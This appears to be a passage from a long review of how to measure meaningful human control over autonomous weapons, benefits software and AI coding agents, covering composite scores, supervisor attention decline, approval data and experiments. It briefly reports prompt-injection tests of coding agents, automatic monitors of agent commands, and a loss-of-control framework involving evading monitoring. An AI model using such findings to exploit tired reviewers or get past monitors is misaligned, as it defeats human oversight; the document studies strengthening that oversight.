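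The threshold could have legal consequences, because Nayak and colleagues include it in draft treaty language. Under the draft, a state would be responsible for harm done by its autonomous cyber weapon unless it showed both that the weapon's score exceeded the threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits.

The hypothetical system would score higher than every documented operation under any weights, because its lowest component score is 0.85 and their highest is 0.70. Whether it passes is much less certain. It would fail if all its scores were just over 0.035 lower, while Volt Typhoon would need all its scores to rise by about 0.215 to pass.

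### What agreement between three raters can show

To test whether other raters would reach similar scores, Nayak and colleagues gave three instances of a large language model the scale and a one-line summary of each of the twelve cases. No instance had access to the paper, its scores or the other instances' answers.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The version they used splits the variation in scores into three parts, as *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* explains: differences between cases, differences between raters (for example, because one is stricter), and leftover error. The coefficient is the share that comes from the cases:

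- ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The result was 0.97 overall and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 for single components, with the lowest value for time. The raters scored every documented operation lower than the researchers had, with a maximum of 0.37 instead of 0.66. But all three raters also scored the hypothetical system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold of 0.875. With those scores, it would pass only if π were no higher than about 0.74 to 0.77. Nayak and colleagues accept that their one example of adequate control did not pass with the raters' scores, and that it is unclear whether any usable system could.

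The high agreement is evidence of reliability, since one language model gave nearly the same scores each time it applied the scale to the same summaries. But raters could still disagree on close cases, because the ICC also depends on how much the cases differ. If the cases' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.035, the ICC is 0.97. If the same raters judged only systems near the threshold, with true scores that had a standard deviation of 0.03, the ICC would be about 0.42. Their errors would be no larger, but they would often disagree about which system was better controlled.

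Agreement between raters also cannot show that the scores are valid, because three instances of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, describes the reproducibility of a judge's scores as "consistency, not correctness". Different models may also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge that applied written scoring rules, and cites earlier work that found such errors between models from different providers.

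The raters' scores differed from the researchers' by 0.20 on average, so at least one of the two sets must be off by 0.10 or more on average, but the probe does not show which. The raters saw only one line about each case, so they may have missed facts that the researchers knew.

Nayak and colleagues have designed, but not yet carried out, a study in which human experts would set the weights and a separate panel would score the cases. The results could depend heavily on who is on the panel. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, even though each panel's combined scores were reliable. Lawyers and engineers might likewise disagree about override, even if each group's scores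 were consistent.

A test of validity would compare the scores with evidence from outside the scale, such as whether operators of systems with high override scores stop them more often in unannounced drills. Nayak and colleagues instead argue that their framework can tell cases apart because it excludes three well-known cyber attacks: two because people directed the actions, and one because the attackers were criminals and not a state. But they excluded these attacks by definition, before scoring them, so the exclusions do not test the score. The only system with a high score is one they designed to qualify.

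### How strong components hide a weak one

A system with perfect scores for four components and 0.60 for override gets a total of 0.88 and passes, although its override score is far below the required 0.93. Nayak and colleagues give this example and call for checking each component separately. However, their draft treaty language refers only to the total, so a state could still cite the 0.88 in its defence.

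A system can pass even if its operator has no time to intervene. If it scores 0 for time and 1 for everything else, its total is 0.90. The operator can abort at any moment but cannot observe an action until it is irreversible.

Offsetting a weak component with strong ones is called compensation. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* explains that the weights in an average express trade-offs, although people usually intend them to express importance. Override has a large weight in the cyber score, but other components can still compensate for it. A loss of 0.10 in override lowers the total by 0.03, and a gain of 0.12 in understanding or 0.30 in audit makes up for that loss.

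The low weight for audit is a problem for another use that Nayak and colleagues suggest, in which an auditor applies the score to a large online platform's recommendation system. They say that audit is the component EU law directly addresses, but a platform that went from no outside access to full access would raise its score by only 0.10.

The handbook also warns that a score can count the same thing twice when its components are correlated. Understanding and prediction together make up half the total, and people who understand a system often predict it better. A state that studied its weapon thoroughly could therefore score higher on both, even if it did nothing to make the weapon easier to stop.

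A second composite score, "Control", comes from a simulation in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026), which tested a procedure for checking security changes that an AI recommends, such as blocking a device. The score is the plain average of four components: whether the records show what changed, whether they show who was responsible and on what evidence, whether they are complete, and whether the system can undo a change within 60 seconds when it has to. Oddly, the procedure averaged 0.97 over 36 scenarios, compared with 0.72 for a scripted imitation of human operators.

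In one scenario, the procedure correctly refused a change because nobody had confirmed the requester's identity, but it kept no record of the refusal. It scored only 0.25, all from the undo component, which gives full marks when there is nothing to undo. The scripted operator scored about 0.71. Three of the four components concern records, and none gives credit for refusing an unauthorised change.

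Agbedo and Qu recalculated the averages with 286 sets of weights, and their procedure scored higher every time. This was inevitable because the procedure had the higher average on every component, and they say the result does not validate the score. The comparison also used somewhat different scoring rules for the two sides and involved no real operators, so it provides little evidence about human control.

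### Means, minimums and floors

One alternative to the weighted average is the weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Perfect scores leave the product unchanged, so a system with four perfect scores and 0.60 for override gets 0.60^0.30, or about 0.86. Another option is to report only the lowest score, here 0.60. A third is to set a separate floor for each component and pass only systems that reach all of them. The table uses the required scores from the main setting as floors, which are 0.93 for override and 0.85 for the rest.

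| System | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Separate floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for 0.60 on override | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | Fails |
| Perfect except for 0 on override | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Perfect except for 0 on time | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| 0.88 on every component | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Fails |
| Hypothetical defence system | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Passes |

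With the weighted average, a weapon that nobody can stop can score 0.70, more than any of the documented operations. The geometric mean gives it 0, but at higher override scores it still lets the other measures make up for much of the shortfall. A fair comparison requires calculating the threshold as a geometric mean too, which makes it about 0.874. A system with four perfect scores then passes if its override score is at least 0.64, compared with 0.58 under the weighted average. Both minimums are far below 0.93. The European Commission handbook says that neither kind of mean is suitable when a gain in one component must not make up for a loss in another.

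Using the lowest score as the overall score prevents high scores from offsetting a low one, but it discards most of the information. A system that scores 0.60 on everything gets the same result as one with four perfect scores and 0.60 for override. This method also treats 0.60 for override and 0.60 for audit as equally bad, though the scale doesn't establish that they are.

Both means also have the same problem as averaging levels of automation, because the descriptions in the cyber score only rank situations. If an operator can abort a system only through a channel that may be unavailable, the system gets 0.5 for override. With perfect scores elsewhere, it totals 0.85 and fails. If Nayak and colleagues had assigned 0.6 to this situation, the system would total 0.88 and pass. A floor can avoid this problem if the requirement is stated in words, such as "a designated operator must be able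 to abort at any time".

Floors would also change the result for the hypothetical defence system. Its total is high enough for any π up to 0.90, but its prediction score is 0.85, so it fails the prediction floor when π exceeds 0.85.

With floors, a good system can easily fail because of measurement error. If a system that deserves to pass has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests, and the errors are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. A system just below one floor also fails, however good it is otherwise.

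### When one component can replace another

The right way to combine components depends on how they work together. In a chain, every step must succeed, so the success rates should be multiplied. When the benefits office planted wrongful refusals, 80% were noticed, an override was attempted for 60% of those, and 75% of the attempts were completed. Multiplying these rates gives the share of planted refusals that were corrected, 36%. Averaging them gives about 72%, twice that share.

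*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) rates the danger from an AI model by multiplying its scores for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, on the view that loss of control requires all three. The three scores are averages of test results, so their product is not a probability. A model that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125, which does not mean a one-in-eight chance of loss of control.

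Components can replace each other if they do the same job. Suppose an office can stop its software by pressing a button, which works 90% of the time, or by cutting the network connection, which works 80% of the time. If the two fail independently, at least one works 98% of the time. Multiplying the two rates would give 72%, so having a backup would lower the office's score.

A single index can use both approaches. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) calculates its Human Development Index from health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain that it first averages two measures of education, the years of schooling adults have had and the years children can expect, so that a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. It then takes the geometric mean of the health, education and income scores. Benin scores 0.213 for adults' schooling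 and 0.578 for children's, which average 0.396. Combined with 0.628 for health and 0.550 for income, this gives an index of 0.515.

Whether one component of human control can make up for another often depends on whether people can undo the outcome. If a reviewer misses a wrongful refusal of benefits, a later audit can often put it right. After a mistaken missile strike, an audit can only help prevent the next mistake. A formula that suits a benefits office may therefore be dangerous for a weapon. The type of failure matters too, since extra time can make up for an operator's slowness but not for a failure to notice the fault.

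### Reporting a profile without a total

Organisations can also report the components side by side, without a total. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports five checks separately in a plan for auditing software that learns by trial and error, because earlier checks had given conflicting results that a single score would have hidden.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, presents a framework that describes control without scoring it. Calvert drew on research about weapons, automated cars and healthcare, and on related ideas such as certification and AI whose decisions people can contest. The framework maps everyone who can influence a system, from its user to its designers, regulators and society at large. An organisation applies it in five parts:

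1. It identifies the parts of the system and sorts them by how close they are to its operation.
2. It works out which people and machines can operate the system directly, and how they can learn from experience.
3. It does the same for people further away, such as designers and regulators, and considers how they can evaluate and change the system.
4. It follows the chain of control from each person to the technology, checks whether that person has the necessary knowledge and ability, and looks for backups. This covers the tracing condition.
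5. It examines how designers build human reasons into the system and keep checking that it responds to them. This covers the tracking condition.

The resulting diagram shows who can control what and where the design has gaps. In Calvert's example of AI diagnosis, the organisation first establishes whether physicians, hospitals or suppliers are ultimately responsible. It then decides when a physician must approve a diagnosis and when the software should warn that its confidence is low. Finally, doctors, managers, regulators and patient groups help refine the plan.

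This can reveal problems that the cyber score does not cover, such as a supplier with no way to learn about mistakes and correct the software. But the diagram does not show how often physicians notice a wrong diagnosis, so two hospitals could have identical diagrams even if physicians catch most errors in one and hardly any in the other. Calvert offers the framework as guidance and does not test whether it improves control. According to Calvert, research on quantifying meaningful human control is still under way and appears to be very specific to each field.

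Calvert also mentions an earlier method that does produce a number, for the tracing condition in automated cars. It rates four aspects out of 5: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of one's moral responsibility. The final score is the lowest of the four. A car that could switch between human and automated driving got 5, 4, 2 and 2, so it scored 2. Taking the lowest rating suits this kind of scale because it depends only on the order of the ratings. But for each aspect, the method uses the highest rating of anyone involved. An engineer who understands the car and a driver who can steer it could together produce a high score, even if neither could do both.

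With a profile, each reader decides how much each component matters. A ministry choosing among forty systems will still have to rank them, and if officials do this informally, nobody else can inspect their weights. If the ministry publishes a formula, critics can at least recalculate the totals and see where high scores on some components have offset low scores on others. The ministry could get much of this benefit by publishing the full profile, rejecting systems that score below a set minimum on any component, and using a total only to rank the rest.

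A profile can also keep each measure in its own unit. The benefits office might report these invented results:

| Component | Result | Floor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling faulty recommendations from sound ones (d′) | 1.5, plausibly 0.8 to 2.2 | 1.0 | Unclear |
| Intervening in time | 85%, plausibly 82% to 88% | 80% | Passes |
| Overrides that take effect | 75%, plausibly 70% to 80% | 95% | Fails |

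The office would have to repair its override controls before anyone could approve the system. It would also have to test its reviewers on more planted faults, because the result for d′ is too imprecise to show whether they reach the floor.

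## How control changes during operation

The benefits office's profile gives one figure for each component, such as an 85% chance that a supervisor intervenes in time. This figure could be the average of 95% early in a shift and 75% at the end. Supervisors' attention falls during long shifts, and their workload rises when several cases go wrong together. A network failure can disable the stop button for an hour, and a change in the law can bring in claims unlike any in the tests.

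Software updates can also make a result obsolete within weeks. The AI company Anthropic's article about its own coding agent, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an outside firm's tests of how well coding agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The firm tested the versions available on 17 July, but by the time the article came out on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of one of the safety checks. Calvert describes how designers' updates can also improve control over an automated car, as can drivers' growing experience.

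A record of control should therefore consist of readings taken at known times, ideally one for each decision that matters.

### A mission with a five-minute outage

Suppose an operator supervises an uncrewed patrol vehicle for 100 minutes. The measure of control is the chance that the operator would stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. It is 0.95 while the radio link works. When the link fails for five minutes, it drops to 0.05, because the link might come back just in time. The average over the whole mission is still high:

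- time average = (95 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.905

The vehicle makes ten consequential decisions, such as whether to enter a crowded street, and eight of them fall in the outage. Averaging over the decisions gives a very different result:

- decision-weighted average = (2 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.23

If every decision is equally likely to be wrong, the operator would stop only 23% of the wrong ones. In practice, outages may well coincide with decisions, because an enemy has the most reason to jam the link near the target, where the vehicle also has the most decisions to make.

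An evaluator could instead report the lowest reading, or how long control stayed below a floor. The table compares these summaries for four missions, with a floor of 0.80:

| Mission | Time average | Decision-weighted average | Minimum | Time below floor | Decisions below floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage during eight decisions | 0.905 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 5 minutes | 8 of 10 |
| Outage while the vehicle is parked | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 minutes | 0 of 10 |
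| Steady control at 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 minutes | 0 of 10 |
| Steady control at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100 minutes | 10 of 10 |

The minimum shows the outage, but it is the same whether the vehicle was making decisions or standing still at the time. It also depends on how often someone takes a reading. A tester who takes one every ten minutes has a 50% chance of catching a five-minute outage.

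Time below the floor counts a small shortfall the same as a complete loss of control. The last mission spends 20 times as long below the floor as the first, yet its operator would stop 75% of wrong decisions, compared with 23% in the first. Counting the decisions below the floor has the same weakness, though it distinguishes the first two missions. The decision-weighted average gives sensible results in all four cases, but it can hide one uncontrolled decision among a hundred well-controlled ones. Reporting the average with the number of decisions below the floor would address both problems.

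Decisions also differ in how much harm they can do. If one of the eight decisions in the outage could do as much harm as the other nine combined, it should get nine times the weight of each other decision, and the average falls from 0.23 to 0.15.

### How attention falls

Control can also decline without any technical failure. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in which they approved or rejected commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary ones. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, so the overall figure overstates control late in a session nearly threefold.

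Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, which would exaggerate the effect of time. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they also became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

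Asking for approval more often can reduce control if the reviewer's attention falls with every request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, not experiments on people. Anthropic's figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions a day. If a filter sends the reviewer 20 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer detects 17% of those, the reviewer stops about 1.4 dangerous actions a day. If another filter sends 500 requests, with all ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer detects 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% of those in the rest, and so stops only about 0.6 a day.

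The problem gets worse when several agents work at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

### Control exercised in advance

An operator who can't intervene during an outage may still have influenced what the vehicle does, through instructions, limits and authorisations. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how NATO forces exercise this kind of control before an attack. The process has six phases, which often overlap or repeat:

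1. The commander turns political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff develop possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets.
3. Staff choose suitable weapons and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

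Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns the fifth phase. Ekelhof argues that people make critical decisions well before that phase, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. On an ICRC blog, Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff vet the target before take-off, and the bombs steer themselves to its coordinates by GPS. The pilot flies within range and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it, usually without seeing the target.

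The pilot's own control over the choice of target would measure close to zero, even though many people examined that choice. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the military organisation, and that asking only about the person who releases the weapon misses most of it. The account is based on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, and on exercises and courses. It shows who makes which decision, but not how often the earlier checks catch a mistake. Researchers could measure that by planting errors in the intelligence for an exercise.

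Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful in many situations if a state follows targeting steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapon given the conditions at the time.

Control in advance may be the only workable kind when an operation is too fast or too slow for human attention. Devitt proposes that commanders rehearse such operations in simulation before they authorise them. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence that acts in fractions of a second, and speed up an underwater patrol on which little happens. Devitt offers this as a method for writing authorisations and does not test it. Devitt also describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean by itself and switches to remote control when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision.

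People who use coding agents also exercise much of their control early. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. The gap suggests that people think harder about plans, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

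### How control in advance weakens

An approval depends on facts that can change. Suppose staff approve an attack on a building because it is empty, and there is a 3% chance each hour that civilians move in. The probability that the building is still empty falls to 83% after six hours and 48% after a day. A fresh check that found it empty would raise the probability again. Ekelhof stresses that staff have to keep updating their intelligence because targets and their surroundings change continually.

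Forces can also run out of targets prepared in advance. Analysing a complex set of targets may take many months, and Ekelhof warns that forces could use up their prepared targets within days or weeks of the start of a war. They would then mostly react to events. On missions that react to events, pilots get only the information they need to attack effectively, and may not know what type of target they are attacking.

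Some limits hold whatever happens during operation. A vehicle whose navigation system confines it to a fixed area will stay there even if every assumption about the mission was wrong, but civilians can still enter the area. Similarly, an agent without permission to delete files can still overwrite their contents.

Suppose the commander of the patrol mission set limits beforehand that block 70% of wrong decisions, with or without a link. If the limits and the operator catch errors independently, control during the outage rises from 0.05 to 0.715, and the decision-weighted average rises from 0.23 to 0.77. Now suppose the commander wrote the limits for an empty industrial estate, but there is a street market there that day. If the limits block only 20% of wrong decisions in those conditions, the average is 0.38, although a test on the empty estate would have given 0.77.

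### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents provide the most data on how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. At the time, the program asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have everything approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

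These figures compare users at different stages, and the most experienced group is unusual. The analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Their figures for Claude Code differ from the company's in several ways:

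| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns | Over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier | 55 minutes or more |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, around 9% for experienced ones | 3.5–5.2% |
| Which is more common | The agent asks for clarification | The user interrupts |

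In the published logs, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Interruptions stayed at about the same rate over time, which is consistent with the finding that they rise with experience, because new users may have kept joining. Users objected after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting the agent once it had finished. Correction at that point still works for unreleased code, but it comes too late for a command that has already deleted something.

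Most turns are short, so an average would hide the longest periods when agents work alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about selected customers, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Tasks are also getting larger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that more than 70% of users of its coding agent, Codex, gave it a task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. The hour describes the size of the task, and the agent may finish it much faster.

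### What fewer approvals can mean

Anthropic interprets its figures as evidence of a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together. But an experienced user who has turned off approval requests can no longer use them to reject actions, so some interruptions merely replace rejections. A fair comparison would add rejections and interruptions together.

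It would also leave out interruptions that have little to do with control. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users had received enough help to continue by themselves.

People who let agents act with fewer approvals may not make up for it by monitoring them more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. However, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agents did ask, and they showed no sign of using more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the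 code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The developers reported these habits themselves, and their actual behavior may differ.

The overnight run at Nuro shows why control over code and control over actions should be measured separately. The engineer could still reject all three code changes in the morning, and so kept control over the code. But any command the agent ran at 2 a.m. had already taken effect by then, and if the engineer was asleep, only limits set in advance could have stopped it.

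People may lose little control by giving up approvals if they rarely used them to catch mistakes. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces the user's approval with an automatic check of each action. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers rejected only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding manual approval would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The automatic check makes an agent safer without increasing the user's live control over it, although users still exercise some control in advance by choosing what it must block.

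The user's role can change during a session. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. A user who was free to look away then has to approve each action after a long period of not following the work.

Default settings also affect how often users approve actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, except for people who had already chosen another setting. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A researcher who compared July with September would therefore find fewer approvals in September, even if no user had become more trusting or less careful.

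### Estimating control from logs and sensors

Occasional tests cannot reveal a lapse while it is happening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching the logs for a drop in how often a person disagrees with an agent. It also suggests checking whether the agent's answers become more confident or easier to skim as the person tires, which could lead the person to review them less carefully.

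A falling rate of disagreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate. If a reviewer who used to reject 4% of outputs now rejects 2%, the reviewer may be missing more faults, or the agent may be making fewer. In a small sample, the drop may also be due to chance. A reviewer whose true rejection rate is still 4% has a 23% chance of rejecting two or fewer of 100 outputs.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied logs of 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The code changes did not become smaller over the period. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

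Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That evidence is weak because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on than one who asks for corrections, and better code needs fewer comments. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not show that reviewers read more carefully. Without a separate measure of the code's quality, we cannot tell from the logs whether control declined.

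Eye trackers and heart-rate monitors record the person directly, but in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished the faults people caught from those they missed. Someone can look straight at an error without recognising it, and a high workload signal may mean that a supervisor is struggling or that they are examining a difficult case properly.

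Even a fairly accurate sensor would raise many false alarms if lapses in attention were rare. Suppose it detects 80% of inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones. If a supervisor is inattentive 5% of the time, only about 30% of its alarms will be correct. The sensor could still be useful for suggesting a break, but its alarms would be poor evidence that a supervisor had neglected the job.

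### Readiness between rare interventions

The better a system works, the fewer chances a supervisor has to demonstrate control. If a supervisor needs to intervene once a month, the log contains one measurement of control for about 160 hours of work. That measurement is a poor guide to the supervisor's current control if they were fresh when they intervened and have now been watching a screen for six hours.

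A button that the supervisor has to press every few minutes, like the devices that check whether a train driver is still responding, would detect sleep or absence, but not whether the supervisor understands the situation. Pressing it can also become as automatic as approving a request.

Seeded failures provide better readings, but an organisation cannot plant one every few minutes without changing the job. If it planted one at a random time in each eight-hour shift, 60 supervisors working five shifts each would provide 300 readings, or about 37 for each hour of the shift. That is enough to reveal a large decline in the group. Random timing also avoids a problem in Anthropic's experiment, where people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see the dangerous command after many requests.

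Like drill results, the curve describes the group rather than any one supervisor, but an organisation can still use it to decide when supervisors should hand over. If detection drops sharply after four hours, the organisation could change supervisors before then, or schedule the decisions that are hardest to reverse for the start of a shift. It would have to measure the curve again after a major system update, because supervisors' attention may decline differently if the system fails less often or in less obvious ways.

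## Experiments that tested measures of control

A valid measure of control should give different results for designs that leave people with different amounts of control. Three Dutch experiments tested candidate measures on volunteers, who sorted patients in a simulated pandemic, steered a simulated car or worked with a simulated firefighting robot. All three combined questionnaires with records of what the volunteers did.

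### Triage in a simulated pandemic

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), 21 volunteers without medical training played a physician in an overcrowded hospital. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration care. Patients kept arriving, and the volunteers had to send each one to intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) or home. They followed a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines and used their own values where the guidelines didn't settle the choice.

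Everyone sorted four sets of 16 patients. They did the first set alone and the other three with software, in random order:

- Advice: the software shows data on earlier patients and recommends a decision, and the human decides.
- Division: the human assigns some patients to the software, which can hand difficult cases back.
- Autonomy: the software sorts all the patients, using the guidelines and the values that the volunteer stated beforehand.

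Van den Bosch and colleagues measured three kinds of control:

| Kind of control | What it should record | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Whether the person feels in control | Ratings of four statements and of satisfaction with the decisions on four patients |
| Normative | Whether the team follows outside rules | Share of decisions that fit the guidelines, as judged by an experienced ambulance nurse |
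| Moral | Whether the team acts on the person's own values | Average of +1, 0 or −1 for each decision |

Only normative control clearly differed between designs. Compliance with the guidelines was highest with division, followed by advice, and lowest when people worked alone, although the gap between working alone and autonomy could be due to chance. Self-rated control and satisfaction with the decisions did not differ detectably (p-values of about 0.10 and 0.29, calculated from the published test statistics). With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

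Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their subjective measures could detect differences in control, but the ratings that differed were about the task. With the autonomous software, volunteers liked the task less, found it less believable and felt less burdened by moral choices. These differences could mean that volunteers had less control or just that they had less to do.

The four statements about control may also have been poor measures of it. Two were about time pressure and keeping an overview, two were about whether the decisions were good, and none was about whether the volunteer could have changed a decision. The researchers note that someone could feel little control over the software and still think it had distributed the care well.

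### What guideline compliance recorded

People who worked alone made every decision themselves but followed the guidelines less than people who gave away some of their patients, so compliance probably reflected the quality of the help rather than the degree of control. With the autonomous software, the volunteer could not influence individual decisions, so the result mainly compares the software's formula with the nurse's judgement. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a system can follow the rules by coincidence.

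Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because everyone worked alone first and the practice session had not included sorting patients. The comparison between the three software designs does not have this problem because their order was random. Division and advice both beat autonomy, which suggests that people's involvement improved the results.

The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A volunteer who saved the last intensive care bed for a sicker patient would therefore have counted as breaking the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some volunteers did this to help more patients overall, but they cannot confirm it with their design. The shortage of beds also made full compliance impossible, and only 54% of decisions complied.

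### Why the moral measure stayed near zero

The average moral score was −0.02 for people working alone, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with division and −0.14 with autonomy. Van den Bosch and colleagues found no detectable difference between the designs, or between the overall average and zero. They mainly blame their questionnaire, which asked whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count, and in which direction. They now think such direct questions do not make people reflect deeply enough, and suggest using realistic scenarios or a conversation instead.

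The questionnaire cannot be the whole explanation, because the autonomous software acted on the same answers that the measure used. Even if the answers were shallow, its decisions should have matched them. The software calculated a score for each patient:

- triage score = severity of symptoms (1, 2 or 3) + sum of five characteristics (each from −1 to 1) ÷ 5

The characteristics were fitness and the four social factors. If beds were free, a score of 3 or more meant intensive care, a score from 2 up to 3 meant the ward, and a lower score meant home. In the paper's example, a volunteer favours patients who are older, female, married and employed in healthcare. A 62-year-old married female care worker with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and goes to the ward. A single 28-year-old male librarian with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and goes home.

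The volunteer's values decided which of the two patients got a bed. Yet the moral measure scores sending a favoured patient to the ward as 0, because it treats that decision as unrelated to the volunteer's values. It scores sending a favoured patient home as −1, even if the patient has only mild symptoms. A team could therefore follow someone's values and still score close to zero. A fairer test would use pairs of patients who differ in only one characteristic and check whether the favoured one gets more care.

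### Steering a car that fails silently

In the driving experiment by George and colleagues, 24 people from the Delft University of Technology community wore a virtual reality headset and used a steering wheel with force feedback. The simulated car drove along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic. Once in every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might fail.

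Each driver completed four drives of under two minutes with each of two kinds of steering. In shared steering, the driver and the car both apply force to the wheel continuously. In traded steering, the car stops steering once the driver applies enough force, and resumes when the driver has let go for more than a second. After each drive, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of these came from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed.

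Four of the eight predicted differences in behaviour appeared:

| Measure | Traded compared with shared steering, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure began | 1.33 slower |
| Strongest force on the wheel | 0.57 higher |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 lower |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer |

The gap in reaction time is large, but the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently for each kind of steering. With shared steering, a reaction began when the driver and the car pushed against each other, and with traded steering, it began when the driver gained authority over the wheel. These definitions may therefore explain part of the gap, and part of the difference in the number of takeovers. Time to collision was defined the same way for both, and it was still better with shared steering, but by a smaller margin.

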